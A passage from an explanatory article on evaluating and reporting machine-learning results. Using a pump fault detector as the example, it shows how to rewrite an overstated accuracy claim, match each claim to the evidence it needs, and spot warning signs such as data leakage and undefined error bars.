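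Several governments have adopted similar language. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to match the conditions of real use as far as practical. It defines external validity as whether test results generalise to real-world conditions, and notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends stating which contexts of use an evaluation is meant to inform. The pump team could start with such a statement, because naming the plant would make it obvious that none of the data came from there.

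### The pump report rewritten

The team's original sentence was "95.0% ± 0.3, hence robust." A corrected version would read:

> The detector's mean accuracy was 95.0% on held-out windows from the 12 recorded operating conditions (1,200 windows, half of them faulty; ten repeats of stratified 5-fold cross-validation). The standard deviation was 0.6 points across ten training seeds with one fixed split, and 0.3 points across the ten repeat means with the training seed fixed. The corrected 95% confidence interval for the mean, 93.5% to 96.5%, is probably too narrow because it treats windows as independent, while windows from one recording could fall in both the training and test parts. On conditions left out of training, accuracy averaged 71% and ranged from 52% to 91% (12 conditions, one network for each). The 95% prediction interval for one new condition is 44% to 98%. All the data came from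 one measurement campaign and one labelling procedure, and no test used recordings from the plant.

The four figures are reported separately because they measure different things and because the interval for the sample already includes the effect of the split. The revised version drops the word "robust" because the detector is stable across seeds and splits but not across operating conditions.

The team should also report how it chose the hyperparameters and what shares of faulty and healthy windows the detector correctly identifies. If it has run the thick-fluid test, it should list all ten scores, since they fall into two clusters.

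The team could write in an abstract: "Accuracy was 95.0% on held-out windows from known operating conditions and averaged 71% (range 52% to 91%) in conditions left out of training." This is one line longer than the original, but a plant manager who reads only the abstract will learn that accuracy drops in new conditions.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) sets out what kinds of evidence different claims about AI require. Its example is a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model's score directly supports a claim about how well it solves such problems, but a claim about reasoning in general also requires evidence that the problems capture what people mean by reasoning. The table lists the minimum evidence required for common claims about a detector. A high-stakes use may need much more.

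| Claim | Least evidence needed | Pump team's position |
|---|---|---|
| "Reproducible" | Shared data and code, and reruns with new seeds and splits | Supported once it shares the data and code |
| "Accurate on similar data" | Whole recordings held out, settings chosen without the test data, and an interval that covers the sample | Partly supported; it split by window, not by recording |
| "Better than the old detector" | Both detectors scored on the same cases, with an interval for the difference that covers seeds and cases | Not tested |
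| "Robust to new conditions" | A score for every held-out condition, a required accuracy set beforehand, and several seeds per condition | Contradicted; only 3 of 12 conditions reached 80% |
| "Works at this plant" | The exact network scored on labelled recordings from the plant | Not tested |
| "Safe to deploy" | All the evidence for this plant, plus missed faults and false alarms at its real fault rate, the cost of each error, and a plan for monitoring and switching off | Not tested |

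Unlike the other claims, "safe to deploy" cannot be established by any accuracy figure, because it also depends on the consequences of a missed fault. The same detector could be acceptable where a miss would waste some electricity but not where it would flood a pump room. The test must also include enough real faults. To support a miss rate below 5%, the detector would have to catch about 60 without missing any.

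### Signs that should prompt a question

A reader can sometimes tell from the accuracy and fold size that a reported spread is too small to come from single-fold scores. If each test fold holds n records and accuracy is p, those scores should have a standard deviation of roughly √(p(1 − p)/n). For the pump team's folds of 240 windows, this is 1.4 points. A single pass of five folds might show as little as 0.5 by luck, but 0.3 is implausibly small, so a reader could work out that the team had averaged scores before calculating the spread. This check doesn't apply to seeds scored on one fixed test set, where a much smaller spread can be genuine.

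Suppose a paper reports a result of 95.0 ± 0.2% across three seeds on one test set of 500 independent images. The limited number of images alone gives a 95% interval of about ± 1.9 points, nearly ten times the reported ± 0.2.

The word "external" also needs checking. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* found that 8.8% of the studies it reviewed misused "external validation" or "independent". It argues that asking where, when and from whom the evaluation data were collected would have caught every case.

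| Sign | Question for the authors |
|---|---|
| Near-perfect accuracy with a tiny spread | Did any patient, device or recording appear in both the training and test data? |
| Thousands of windows from a few recordings | How many independent recordings were there in each class? |
| Three seeds and one test set | What were the three scores, and what is the interval for the test set's size? |
| "±" with no definition | Is this a standard deviation, a standard error or an interval, and over what? |
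| A standard error that shrinks as repeats increase | Did you correct for testing the same records repeatedly? |
| An "external" test set of unstated origin | From what population did the data come, and when and where did someone collect them? |
| The best run in the headline | How many runs did you try, and what was their average? |
| A mean with a large spread | Can you list every score, in case they form two clusters? |
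| Equal numbers of each class in the test set | What share of alarms would be correct at the real rate of faults? |
| "Robust" with nothing after it | Robust to which change, and how did you test it? |

None of these signs proves that a result is wrong. An easy task with a large test set can legitimately produce near-perfect accuracy and a tiny spread. For example, at 99.5% accuracy on 50,000 independent images, sampling error is 0.03 points. Authors who split their data properly can answer the first question in a sentence.

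Some won't be able to answer, often because nobody recorded which window came from which recording. *Machine learning and deep learning for predicting acute exacerbation* (2026), a review of models for chronic lung disease, found that several studies had not kept each patient's observations on one side of the split, and warned that this may have inflated the reported performance. Without patient or recording identifiers, nobody can redo the split, so a reader should treat the score as applying only to patients or recordings that were in the training data, and ask for a new test before relying on it for others.
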